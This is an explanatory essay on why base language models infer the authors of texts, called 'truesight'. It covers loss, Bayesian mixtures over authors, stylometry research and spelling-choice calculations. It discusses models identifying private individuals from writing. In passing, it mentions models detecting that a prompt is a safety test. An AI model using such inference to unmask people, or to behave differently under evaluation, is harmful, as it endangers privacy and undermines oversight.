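# Why base language models learn to infer who wrote a text

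## Base models, next-token prediction and the claim about authors

A base model is a language model trained only to predict how a text continues. Such models can often infer a good deal about the person who wrote the text. For example, the pseudonymous researcher janus gave gpt-4-base, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, an unsigned forum comment followed by the words "comment by". The model assigned about 92% probability to gwern, the username of the person who had written the comment.

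The usual explanation is that base models learn to infer who wrote a text as a by-product of learning to predict the next token. An estimate of who is writing makes the next words easier to predict, and training rewards anything that improves those predictions. The same reasoning applies to the writer's name, age, sex, education, native language and opinions. Whether it holds depends on what the training consists of and how developers score predictions.

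### How a language model learns to predict text

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word or a name may take several. In the test with the forum comment, the right answer was a username whose first token was "gw" with a space in front of it.

In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities add up to one. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022) writes this as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the next token and x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ is the context. The model can generate text without any further training. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats.

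Pretraining applies the same procedure to a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, articles, forum threads and other documents. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an optimisation algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the correct answer is already in the text.

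The score at each position is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, 0.25 costs 2 bits, 0.125 costs 3, and complete confidence in the right token costs nothing. Confident mistakes are expensive. If the model gave the actual token one chance in a thousand, the loss is about 10 bits. In the forum test gpt-4-base gave "gw" a probability of about 0.85, which corresponds to a loss of 0.24 bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms instead and report losses in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

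The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If a model gives the four tokens of a phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, the losses are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, for a total of 7 bits, or 1.75 bits per token. Perplexity is two to the power of the average loss in bits per token. Here it is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, which means that the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to an even choice among 3.4 tokens. Lower is better for both measures. A saving of 0.1 bits per token lowers perplexity by about 7%, whatever the starting point.

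### Base models and assistants

Pretraining produces a base model, which most people have never used. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models that have also gone through post-training, which is all the training that comes after pretraining. Post-training includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores that people or other programs give its outputs.

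A base model given a question continues the document that contains it, rather than answering as an assistant would. The most likely continuation may be an answer, more questions from the same exam, or a complaint from another forum user that someone asked the same thing last week.

Andreas argues that when the writers of a corpus hold incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect a base model as a whole to encode a belief about any given proposition. Beliefs belong only to the particular writer whose text the model is continuing, and the model starts with no commitment to a particular writer. Each new token narrows the range of possible writers. In his example, a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and the model happens to sample "sentient" next. A plausible continuation then has to fit an author who believes in sentient rutabagas and probably holds other unusual views.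 Very few documents in the corpus can have made this exact claim, so the model cannot simply copy what usually follows it.

Base models give clearer evidence than assistants of what pretraining teaches. Any ability in a pure base model must come from pretraining, whereas an assistant's ability may come from either pretraining or post-training, which has aims other than predicting text.

Outsiders cannot always tell whether a model is a base model or has had further training. For example, a paper described a 2022 Anthropic model as having had zero steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback. janus noted that it might still have been fine-tuned somewhat toward being a polite and helpful assistant, but other wording in the paper suggested a plain base model, and janus left the question open. janus also reports that certain prompts make post-trained models such as Claude behave much like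 base models again.

### A corpus of many writers

A pretraining corpus contains texts by an enormous number of people who disagree with one another, so the texts constantly contradict each other. A single document is mostly consistent, because it usually has one author with one set of beliefs and one purpose. Andreas starts from this contrast, which he admits is a simplification. Automated processes produce some of the text on the web with no intention behind it, and writing also reflects emotions and other states that a list of beliefs and goals leaves out.

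Authorship is what statisticians call a latent variable, a fact that shapes the text but is not part of it. The model receives no separate field with the writer's name, age or occupation. Some documents contain a byline, a username, a signature, or a phrase such as "as a mother of three", but training treats these as tokens like any others.

An author's name placed before a text helps the model predict the text, so the model learns how that person writes. When the name comes after the text, the model has to predict the name itself, and a correct guess directly lowers the loss. The test with the forum comment had this form. Training on the many comments with usernames in the corpus partly explains the result, because predicting those usernames lowers the loss. When a text is unsigned, inferring the author lowers the loss only by improving predictions of the ordinary words, and the general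 argument relies on this indirect benefit.

### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Authors differ in what they write next, even after the same opening words.
2. The earlier part of a text carries evidence about its author.
3. A predictor that uses this evidence therefore has a lower average loss than an otherwise equal predictor that ignores it.
4. Training lowers the loss, and so it finds predictors that use the evidence.
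5. Base models therefore infer authors, although nobody designed them to.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about human writing and don't depend on computers. An example makes both plausible. A text that spells "colour" with a "u" is more likely to mention a lorry later on than a text that spells it "color". The words are otherwise unrelated, but the same sort of person tends to write both "colour" and "lorry". Texts also contain more of this evidence than readers notice. janus attributes the success of author inference mainly to the quantity of evidence, arguing that a text has too many faint correlations for a human reader to combine, but that a model with a very broad knowledge of text can combine them. The evidence also goes beyond spelling and punctuation. Few people have detailed and original things to say in public about a specialised subject, so the content of a comment can narrow the field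 to a handful of candidates before style is considered.

If those two points hold, probability theory implies that the loss in step 3 is lower, but not by how much. Knowing the author may help very little if topic, grammar and the last few sentences already determine most of what comes next.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that training finds such predictors. A network has limited capacity and a finite corpus, and knowing the author is only one of many things that would help it predict text, along with syntax, facts about the world and the conventions of each genre. Andreas opens with an example of this kind of failure. He gave text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that had already had some post-training, a sentence in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died. The model repeated the sentence, then wrote that grilled cheese had been the mother's favourite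 food and that she had always made it for the narrator in childhood. Every sentence is grammatical, but no author with a coherent memory would have put them together. The model dates from 2022 and is weak by present standards, so the example isn't good evidence of what current models get wrong, but it does show that training can fail to find a better predictor that exists.

A model could instead learn the link between "colour" and "lorry" as a direct association between the two words, without representing the author. This would be simpler for a single pair, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of words. A thousand words typical of British writers form 499,500 pairs, whereas an internal estimate of whether the writer is British needs only one link to each word. This is a reason to expect a trained network to summarize the author, though it doesn't prove that one does.

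The conclusion can therefore be weak or strong. In the weak version, the model's predictions shift as they would if something were estimating the author. In the strong version, the model has an internal state that represents the author and influences its predictions. Andreas defends a limited form of the strong version, in which current models "sometimes" infer "approximate, partial representations" of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and these representations affect the text that follows. He does not conclude that the models are humanlike in any general sense.

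### Who made the claim

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews, and found that it had learned to track whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased, though Radford had not designed it to do so. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* explains that a model can predict the next character of an angry review more accurately if it has registered the anger. The mood of a review is a fact about its writer at the time of writing, so this was a small example of a model inferring something about a writer from text. Inferring a mood is still far from inferring an identity, and product reviews are an unusually favourable genre because the writer's verdict affects almost every sentence.

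Critics had argued that a system trained only on text, without access to the minds or circumstances behind it, could not model why people write. Andreas answered in 2022 with the general argument that predicting text creates a need to model those purposes. Where each document has one author, he wrote, "a reliable LM must infer the likely author of a prefix" to choose statements that the same author would go on to make. He supported this by training a small network on an artificial encyclopedia by three types of author, and by surveying results on larger models, including Radford's.

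In the same year janus published the essay *Simulators*, which describes a model such as GPT as a simulator and the writers and characters in its output as things it simulates. The essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things", janus later said, and was useful because it gave people words for them. For the claim about authors, it was useful because it separated the model from the writer it imitates. That separation naturally raises the question of how the model settles on one writer and not another, and the context is the obvious place to look. According to janus, the same ideas reappeared in *Role play with large language models*, a paper in Nature.

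Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, argues in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what people write is generally harder than being one of the people who write it. For example, a writer already knows their own age, trade and opinions, but a predictor has to infer them from the text to the extent that they affect the words. Yudkowsky's argument is about what the task requires, and he does not measure how well any model does it.

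The shortest statement of the claim comes from a commenter in a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about language models and AI risk took place. The commenter wrote that base models learn to detect information about authors because it is useful for next-token prediction. The commenter did not spell out the five steps of the argument, and assumed that training finds what would be useful.

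### The word "truesight"

The ability is informally called "truesight". The term comes from a loose circle of people known as cyborgs, who use base models at length as tools for writing and thinking. janus is among the most prominent of them. They use the term to mean a model's ability to infer a surprising amount about the process that produced its prompt, including the user's identity, motives and situation. At first the word circulated with anecdotes. janus presented the username test after a discussion of two earlier incidents whose records might no longer exist, and recommended it as a test that anyone with access to gpt-4-base could repeat.

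Gwern, whom the model named in that test, later adopted the term himself. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (2025), he defines truesight as inferring latent variables about the process behind a text, above all about its author. These include age, nationality and sex, and for public figures who have published a lot, often the name as well, sometimes from a single paragraph. He also points out that a correct answer proves the model has the information, but a wrong answer or a refusal may only mean that the prompt failed to draw it out.

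Since then the word has spread and its meaning has loosened. Gwern's website has a bibliography headed *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* (2023), with 44 annotated entries by July 2026. Several entries from 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify particular people from their writing. Others are about models that work out where somebody took a photograph, recognise their own output, or detect that a prompt belongs to a safety test. All of these fit the broad sense of inferring how an input came about, but only some concern authors. Readers also can't estimate a success rate from such a collection, because people are more likely to write up a correct identification than a failed one.

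The LessWrong post *Truesight* proposes a benchmark for measuring what the anecdotes describe. It uses two groups of authors: private authors, who are recruits whose writing never entered the training data, and public authors, whose blogs the model may have seen during training. This separates the ability to identify an author from the ability to infer their traits. From an unsigned text alone, a model can name the author only if their name and writing were in its training data, but it can estimate a stranger's age or education.

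## What it means to infer an author

To say that a model has inferred the author of a text can mean that it has inferred the writer's name, age or mood, or only the type of person the writing suggests. The inference may show in the probabilities of the next words, in the network's internal activations, or in the answer to a question. These are different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

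### Four things a model might infer

Suppose someone posts an unsigned comment on a car forum: "My mum's new car came today and the colour is hideous. Sending it back." A model might link the comment to a named individual, perhaps a user who has complained about the same dealer before. It might estimate an attribute, such as nationality, from "mum" and "colour". It might infer a temporary state, such as annoyance and an intention to return the car. Or it might infer an implied author, the blunt and slightly comic writer the comment suggests, whether or not the real writer is like that.

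A researcher can in principle check an author's name, age or even mood against facts outside the text. An implied author can't be checked this way, because it exists only as a reading of the text. The four also last for different lengths of time. A mood may change within a paragraph, while an attribute such as native language lasts for life.

Even one person's writing style changes over a lifetime. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023, revised 2026), a survey of authorship research, reports a test on six nineteenth-century French novelists. The average probability that a classifier gave to the correct author fell from 0.949 for books published within a year of each other to 0.811 for books fifteen years apart.

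### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas's account of passing states uses the Belief-Desire-Intention model, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A belief B is a person's picture of the current state of the world. A desire D is a ranking of possible future states, and an intention I is a plan for reaching one that the person wants. Andreas describes the production of a corpus in three steps:

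1. The population supplies a writer with certain beliefs and desires: (B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D).
2. The writer forms an intention to communicate something: I ~ p_intention(I | B, D).
3. The writer puts the intention into words, the utterance U: U ~ p_utterance(U | I).

The corpus contains only U. The probability of a text is therefore a sum over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that could have produced it:

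p(U) = Σ p_agent(B, D) · p_intention(I | B, D) · p_utterance(U | I)

Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of p(U), the distribution of utterances. To continue a text well, the model has to infer the author's likely beliefs (B), desires (D) and intentions (I) from the words so far.

Andreas also suggests how to tell beliefs from desires in a system where neither is labelled. A belief carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, while a desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. In the forum comment, the writer's belief that the car has arrived depends on what they saw, and their wish for a better colour shows in the decision to send it back.

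The same account covers people mentioned in a text. Andreas gave text-davinci-002 a passage in which Pat, a physicist, watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. In the model's continuation, Pat predicted that they would fall at the same rate. When the passage instead described Pat as new to the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the generated text added that this was incorrect. In that sample, at least, the model kept Pat's belief separate from the narrator's.

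The equations fit moods and aims better than names and attributes. In them, wording depends only on intention, so two writers with the same intention would choose their words with the same probabilities. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is based on the opposite assumption. Wang gives the example of two close paraphrases, "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her" and "We could not find the right care-giver for her". Writers tend to repeat their preferences among such alternatives. To account for age, region or personal habit, the equations need another variable that acts directly on the wording.

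### The implied author

In 1961, the literary critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "implied author" for the writer whom a text suggests. He argued that readers inevitably form a picture of the author from the way a text is written, however impersonal the author tries to be. Wolf Schmid's handbook entry *Implied Author* (2013) defines the term as the image of the author that a work evokes through its style, ideas and aesthetic choices. Readers of the same work can form different images.

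The implied author can differ sharply from the real one. According to Schmid, Tolstoy in his late years was much less convinced of many of his ideas than the implied authors of his late works were. Dostoevsky's late novels show a remarkable understanding of ideologies that he attacked vehemently as a journalist. A base model has only the text, so when the two differ, the implied author is usually the better guide to the next sentence. The implied authors of one person's works also share features, which Booth called the "career author", and these make it possible to identify that person as the writer of a new text.

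The concept of the implied author has always had critics. Kindt and Müller argue in *The "Implied Author"* that Booth left the concept unclear from the start, and that it blurs the line between describing a text and interpreting it. They note that attempts to define the term often end with Booth's own later suggestion, the "inferred" author. They also object that nobody has shown how to identify the implied author of a given text. A researcher can partly answer this objection with a language model by placing each of two rival descriptions of the writer before the same text and measuring which one gives the lower loss.

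### Inference in predictions, activations and answers

The forum comment also shows how a model can infer an attribute of the writer, such as being British, in one sense but not in another.

A model infers in its predictions that the author is British if "colour" makes "lorry" more probable later in the text. A researcher can test for this by giving the model two versions of a text that differ only in spelling and comparing the probabilities it assigns to later tokens. A model that had learned only direct links between words would also pass this test.

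A model infers a trait of the author, such as being British, in its activations if some internal state carries that information. Researchers usually test for this by training a probe to predict the trait from the activations. Any change in a network's predictions involves some change in its activations, so a probe that only detects the word "colour" is weak evidence. The probe also has to work on texts with other British markers. Even then, the model may not use the information, so Andreas treats its use as a separate claim. To test that claim, a researcher has to alter the activation and see whether the predictions change.

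A model infers the attribute in its answers if it replies "Britain" when someone asks where the writer is from. A base model may have a usable internal state and still fail this test, because it may follow the question with another question. A single correct answer can be luck, so researchers need to score answers over many writers.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared models' predictions with their answers to questions testing ordinary linguistic knowledge. In one example, the direct method compares the probabilities a model assigns to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The other method quotes the phrase and asks the model which word is most likely to come next. Across six models, the direct method generally performed as well as or better than questioning. The models' answers also agreed less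 with their probabilities as the task moved further from plain prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a failed answer is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

They did not test knowledge of authors, and five of the six models had already had some post-training. Still, a question about an author adds the same extra task of reporting on a text rather than continuing it. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) finds that such added demands are a particular problem for small models. Anthropic's interpretability researchers report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that even large assistants can readily put only a small share of their internal representations into words.

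### Topic, genre and website

A model that recognises a gardening forum can predict "mulch" without estimating who is writing. A model can also seem to identify an author when it has only recognised the topic, because each person tends to return to the same subjects.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured how much topic affects judgments of authorship. They trained networks to judge whether two Reddit posts had the same author, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a different-author pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. One network, trained without controlling for topic, scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the data. Its score fell to 0.63 when both posts came from the same subreddit (a themed forum), and to 0.58 when they came from the same conversation.

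The fall probably overstates how much the network relied on topic. In the hardest test, every different-author pair shared a conversation, but only 27% of same-author pairs did, so similar content was misleading. A second network, trained on different-author pairs from the same conversation, scored between 0.69 and 0.71 on all three tests. Some evidence about the author therefore remains when topic doesn't help, though it is weaker than 0.79 suggests.

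Even function words, such as "the" and "of", can vary with topic. Wang describes a study by Mikros and Argiri of two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics. Four of the ten frequent function words they examined varied significantly with topic. When they kept only 22 topic-neutral measures, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, about chance, but its accuracy at identifying the journalist fell only from 96% to 93%.

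Genre can matter more than topic. In another experiment in Wang's survey, 21 students each wrote on six topics in six genres. A classifier identified the writer with 94% accuracy when the topic was new, but only 82% when the genre was new. The linguist Jack Grieve argues that style tests mainly detect small differences in register, the way people adapt language to a situation. Two columnists on the same newspaper may write differently because one tells stories and the other explains. Wang leaves the dispute open, and settling it would require following the same writers across several situations.

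*Speaker Verification in Agent-Generated Conversations* (2024) argues that topic is also partly real evidence about a person. In one comparison Wang reports, heavy rewriting by a language model cut attribution accuracy on blogs by 66.5 percentage points. It made no significant difference on Reuters articles, where each journalist covered a fixed subject and the subject was enough to identify the writer.

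Next-token training does not reward a model for separating author from topic, since information about either improves prediction. The distinction matters to researchers studying what a model has learned. They can compare texts by different writers on one subject, or texts by one writer on many subjects. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes a version of the second method, which keeps only the internal features that stay constant across an author's texts on different topics.

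### Memorised passages and self-descriptions

A model can name Herman Melville after "Call me Ishmael" without analysing the style, because the training data contains that sentence next to his name many times. Testing on text that the model cannot have seen rules out this kind of recall. Hu and Levy worried that their first set of sentences, public since 2018, might be in the training data, so they added 222 items from news articles published in late March 2023. A test of whether a model can name the author needs new text by someone whose older writing is in the training data.

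If a comment contains "I'm 34", a model only needs to read the age. The phrase still helps prediction, but getting the age right on such a text is not evidence that the model can estimate age from style, so researchers have to remove these phrases before testing for that ability. The statement may also be false.

Andreas discusses an experiment that tested a language model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were true. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%. With a prompt containing conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, it fell below 20%. Neither of these two prompts gave information about the facts in the questions. The Professor Smith prompt shows that a model can use an explicit description of a writer. The conspiracy prompt is closer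 to author inference, because the model had to infer from unrelated claims what kind of answers would follow.

### Hard cases

When a forty-year-old novelist writes as a fifteen-year-old narrator, the narrator's age is the better guide to vocabulary and sentence length, since the novelist chose the words to fit. Knowing about the novelist helps predict the plot, in which small details often turn out to matter. The best predictor would use both. A researcher who checked the model's age estimate against the novelist's date of birth would count an estimate of fifteen as an error, even though it helps the model predict the words.

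*Author*, an entry in the living handbook of narratology, defines the real author as the "intellectual creator" of a text, which does not settle who wrote a footballer's ghostwritten memoir. The footballer's life predicts the names, matches and grudges, while the ghostwriter's habits predict the phrasing. The right prediction for the name on the cover is the footballer's. People who speak for someone else seem to keep their own habits. Wang cites a study in which six White House press secretaries remained clearly recognisable although they all did the same job.

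A translator's style usually shows less than a ghostwriter's. When researchers apply Burrows's Delta, a standard comparison of how often texts use the most common words, to translated literature, they usually identify the original author rather than the translator. Knowing the original author therefore helps a model predict even the small words in a translation. Knowing the translator also helps where the original leaves several wordings open.

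A Wikipedia article with fifty editors has no single author, although standard attribution methods assume that every text has one. For such an article, it is more useful to infer an implied author, the neutral voice that the editors share. Schmid notes that readers form such stereotypes for genres and periods as well as for individuals. A model may still benefit from estimating which kind of editor wrote the current paragraph, for instance when the spelling is British, but it has to drop that estimate when another editor's text begins.

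In a forum thread, the author worth inferring is the writer of the current post. The model needs a separate estimate for each participant and has to return to the right one when that person posts again. Usernames help if the text includes them. Without them, the task resembles the hardest condition in *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025), which compares two speakers from the same telephone call. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (2023) found that existing methods did worse as different speakers' topics became more alike. It suggests that attribution is also difficult because people in conversation adapt their style to each other.

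When a text comes from an AI, which author is useful to infer depends on how much of the wording the AI chose. Wang reports a study of 450 essays by learners of English from nine language backgrounds. A classifier identified the writer's first language in 88.9% of the original essays and in 85.1% after a person corrected only clear errors. Its accuracy was 64.9% after a language model corrected the grammar freely, and 28.7% after a model paraphrased the essays. The wording therefore still reflects the human writer after light correction but mostly reflects the model after paraphrasing.

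If a model wrote the whole text, knowing which model it was may help predict it more than knowing which writer the user asked it to imitate. For *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that varied the requested author's education, ethnicity, gender and other traits. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeatedly used the same plots and names such as Amara, whichever author the prompt described. All three models are old, and Hamilton relied partly on reading the stories by hand. More recent imitations of French novelists also vary with the model that wrote them. A classifier trained on genuine texts attributed 84% of Mistral's imitations of Proust to Proust, but only 49% of GPT's.

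## Why inferring the author lowers prediction loss

If authors differ and their texts carry evidence of who they are, a predictor that uses this evidence has a lower average loss. The derivation of this third step is short, and it also gives an upper bound on the extra loss from inferring the author instead of knowing who it is.

### The corpus as a mixture of authors

Suppose that every document in a corpus comes about in two stages. Chance first picks an author a with probability π(a), which is that author's share of the documents. The author then writes a document x with probability p(x | a). A reader who sees the documents without names sees text with the probabilities

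m(x) = Σ π(a) · p(x | a)

where the sum runs over all authors. Statisticians call m a mixture. An "author" here can be one person, a group such as British writers, or any other latent variable that stays the same throughout a document.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues use the same two stages to explain how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. First a "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, is drawn at random, and then the document is generated from it. Andreas's artificial encyclopedia has three types of author, each writing a third of the articles. One type believes a first set of propositions, another believes a second set, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions.

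In pretraining, the corpus supplies the starting probabilities. In many uses of Bayesian statistics, somebody has to choose them, and others can dispute the choice. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) points out that when training data come from many sources, the sampling procedure defines a mixture, whether or not the developers think of it that way. If 2% of the documents come from one forum, its users together have a starting probability of 2%.

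### The best prediction is an average over authors

Let c be the text so far and y a possible next token. The mixture gives y the probability m(cy) / m(c), where cy is the text with y added. Written out, this is

m(y | c) = Σ π(a | c) · p(y | c, a)

The second factor is the probability that author a would write y next. The first is the posterior, the probability that a is the author after the text so far has had its effect:

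π(a | c) = π(a) · p(c | a) / m(c)

The prediction is therefore an average of the probabilities each author would give the next token, weighted by how likely that author is to be the writer. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* also gives the rule for updating the weights after each token. Each author's weight is multiplied by the probability that author gave the token, then divided by the probability the whole mixture gave it. Authors gain weight if they gave the token a higher probability than the mixture did, and lose weight if they gave it a lower one.

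Suppose the encyclopedia's two sets of propositions are equally large and don't overlap, and that authors pick from their own beliefs at random. If an article opens with a proposition from the first set, its author can't be someone who believes only the second. The opening is also twice as likely to come from someone who believes only the first set as from someone who believes both, because a person who believes both has twice as many propositions to choose from. The probability that the author believes only the first set therefore rises from 1/3 to 2/3. A second and third proposition from that set raise it to 4/5 and then 8/9, while a single proposition from the second set would reduce it to zero.

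No other predictor has a lower average loss. If q is any predictor, its average loss per document exceeds the mixture's by

D(m ‖ q) = Σ m(x) · log₂( m(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible documents. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. By a result called Gibbs' inequality it is never negative, and it is zero only when q and m are identical. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the mixture is the unique best predictor. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, prove the corresponding result for each position in a text.

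Any method that reaches the lowest possible loss makes the same predictions as the formula, however it calculates them, so an ideal predictor doesn't have to contain a list of authors with a weight for each. The result therefore supports the weak version of the conclusion, in which a model predicts as if it were estimating the author.

A small example shows how the loss depends on the posterior. Two equally common groups of writers differ only in spelling. Whenever a word has a British and an American form, writers in the British group choose the British form with probability 0.9 and writers in the American group choose it with probability 0.1. Each choice is independent once the group is known. After one British spelling, the posterior for the British group is 0.9, so the probability that the next choice is also British is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected loss on that next choice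 is

0.82 × log₂(1/0.82) + 0.18 × log₂(1/0.18) = 0.680 bits

A predictor that left the groups at even odds would have an expected loss of 1 bit. One that gave the British group a probability of only 0.7 would have an expected loss of 0.772 bits, and one that treated the British group as certain would have 0.723. Treating the most likely author as certain is therefore better than ignoring the evidence but worse than averaging. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) draws the same distinction for language models, between averaging over hypotheses and selecting the most probable one.

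### The cost of not knowing the author

An informed predictor knows the author from the start and uses p(y | c, a) directly. The mixture has to work the author out, and its predictions early in a document suffer. There is a limit on the total damage. Since m(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is π(a) · p(x | a), it follows that

m(x) ≥ π(a) · p(x | a)

Taking negative logarithms of both sides turns this into a statement about loss:

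loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the informed predictor + log₂(1/π(a))

The last term doesn't depend on the length of the document. For an author who wrote one document in a million, log₂(1/π(a)) is about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token over a 1,000-token document. If all eight billion people were equally likely to be the writer, the term would be only 33 bits. The bound holds for every document, not just on average. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) shows that it also holds for an infinite list of authors, as long as each has positive weight.

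The bound limits how much worse prediction can be when a model has to infer the author than when it knows the author. It doesn't measure how much an author's identity helps. For example, two authors could each have a weight of one in a million and write in exactly the same way, so knowing which of them wrote a text wouldn't improve prediction.

The average gap is the mutual information between author and document, written I(A; X). Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, define mutual information as the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. Uncertainty here means entropy, the average loss of a predictor that has the right probabilities. Mutual information is symmetric, so

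I(A; X) = H(X) − H(X | A) = H(A) − H(A | X)

The first form is the average loss on documents without the author's name, minus the average loss with it. The second is the uncertainty about the author before reading the document, minus the uncertainty after. The two are equal, so for each bit a document reveals about its author, the mixture incurs one bit of extra loss while inferring the author. If the text reveals nothing about its author, the mixture incurs no extra loss.

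Jeon and colleagues divide the total, I(A; X), among the document's tokens. At each position, the mixture's average extra loss is the conditional mutual information I(Y; A | C), where Y is the next token and C is the text so far. This is how much the author's name would still help someone who had read C to predict Y. These amounts usually shrink as the text goes on, but they can rise again. For example, a writer's politics may have no effect on three pages about a holiday but a large effect on the first sentence about taxes that follows.

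A predictor that ignores the evidence about authorship has no such limit. It keeps the authors at their original proportions throughout:

q(y | c) = Σ π(a) · p(y | c, a)

A predictor that doesn't infer the author can still use the text so far for grammar and anything else that affects what each author would write. But at every position where the possible authors would write different things, it has a higher loss than a predictor that is given the author's identity, so the total extra loss keeps growing as long as they differ.

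Its extra loss at a position, compared with the mixture, is the divergence between the two predictions. This is zero if all the authors would give the next token the same probabilities, or if the posterior over authors still equals the prior. Steps 1 and 2 rule out these two cases. The extra loss could still be zero by coincidence, for example if the evidence only shifts weight between two authors who agree about the next token.

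### Twenty spelling choices

The two spelling groups show how these costs build up. Ignoring earlier choices means giving each spelling a probability of 0.5, at a cost of 1 bit per choice. Knowing the group brings the expected loss down to

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits

The mixture starts with no evidence about the author, so its loss on the first choice is 1 bit. Its average loss on the second is 0.680 bits, as calculated above. If the first two choices agree, which has probability 0.82, the posterior for the matching group is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, and the expected loss on the third choice is 0.499 bits. If they disagree, which has probability 0.18, the posterior returns to even odds and the expected loss is 1 bit. The average loss on the third choice is therefore 0.82 × 0.499 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.589 bits. It falls to 0.529 bits on the fourth choice and 0.504 on the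 fifth, and approaches 0.469 on later ones.

The expected totals, in bits, are as follows.

| Choices | Ignoring the evidence | Inferring the group | Knowing the group | Cost of inferring rather than knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.68 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.27 | 1.41 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.30 | 2.34 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.69 | 4.69 | 1.00 |
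| 20 | 20.00 | 10.38 | 9.38 | 1.00 |

The last column approaches 1 bit but never exceeds it. The bound is 1 bit because each group has a weight of 1/2 and log₂ 2 is 1. Over 20 choices, inferring the group saves 9.62 of the 10.62 bits that knowing it would save. Crutchfield and Feldman describe the loss in the second column as regularity turned into apparent randomness. A predictor that ignores earlier choices treats the spellings as tosses of a fair coin.

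These are averages, and inferring the author can increase the loss on an individual text. If a writer uses the other group's spelling six or more times out of 20, the mixture does worse than a predictor that ignores the evidence. This happens in about one text in 90.

A predictor that uses only the last one or two choices cannot match the mixture, because it cannot accumulate evidence from the whole text. With one previous choice, its expected loss is 0.680 bits on every choice after the first and 13.92 bits in total. With two, the total is 12.29 bits. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor with no memory of earlier symbols cannot in general match the mixture, however powerful it is in other respects. They add that the argument extends to any fixed window, although longer windows should give better approximations.

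Each British spelling multiplies the odds on the British group by nine and each American spelling divides them by nine, so the mixture only has to track the difference between the two counts. After 14 British and 6 American spellings, for instance, the odds are 9⁸ to 1 in favor of the British group. The mixture can use this one running number to predict later words, instead of linking each of them directly to every earlier one.

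### When the premises fail or hold only partly

When two authors write exactly alike, no text can shift the odds between them, and telling them apart would not improve a predictor's guesses. Telling apart nearly identical authors barely helps. If the groups in the spelling example used British forms 51% and 49% of the time, knowing the group would save about 0.0003 bits per choice, or 0.006 bits over all 20. Xie and colleagues' proof that the posterior settles on the true source requires a "distinguishability condition", under which that source must differ enough from every other. Without that condition, a predictor may never identify the author, but confusing two sources adds little to its loss if they make nearly the same predictions.

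Some writers are easier to confuse than others. In *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents*, Rosen-Zvi, Griffiths and colleagues (2004) measured how much pairs of machine-learning researchers differed in the topics of their conference papers. Using a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence and 400 topics, they found a distance of 2.52 for the closest pair, who had no joint papers in the collection. The median over all pairs was 5.52 and the largest distance was 16.61. These distances measure only subject matter, so the closest pair might still have very different styles.

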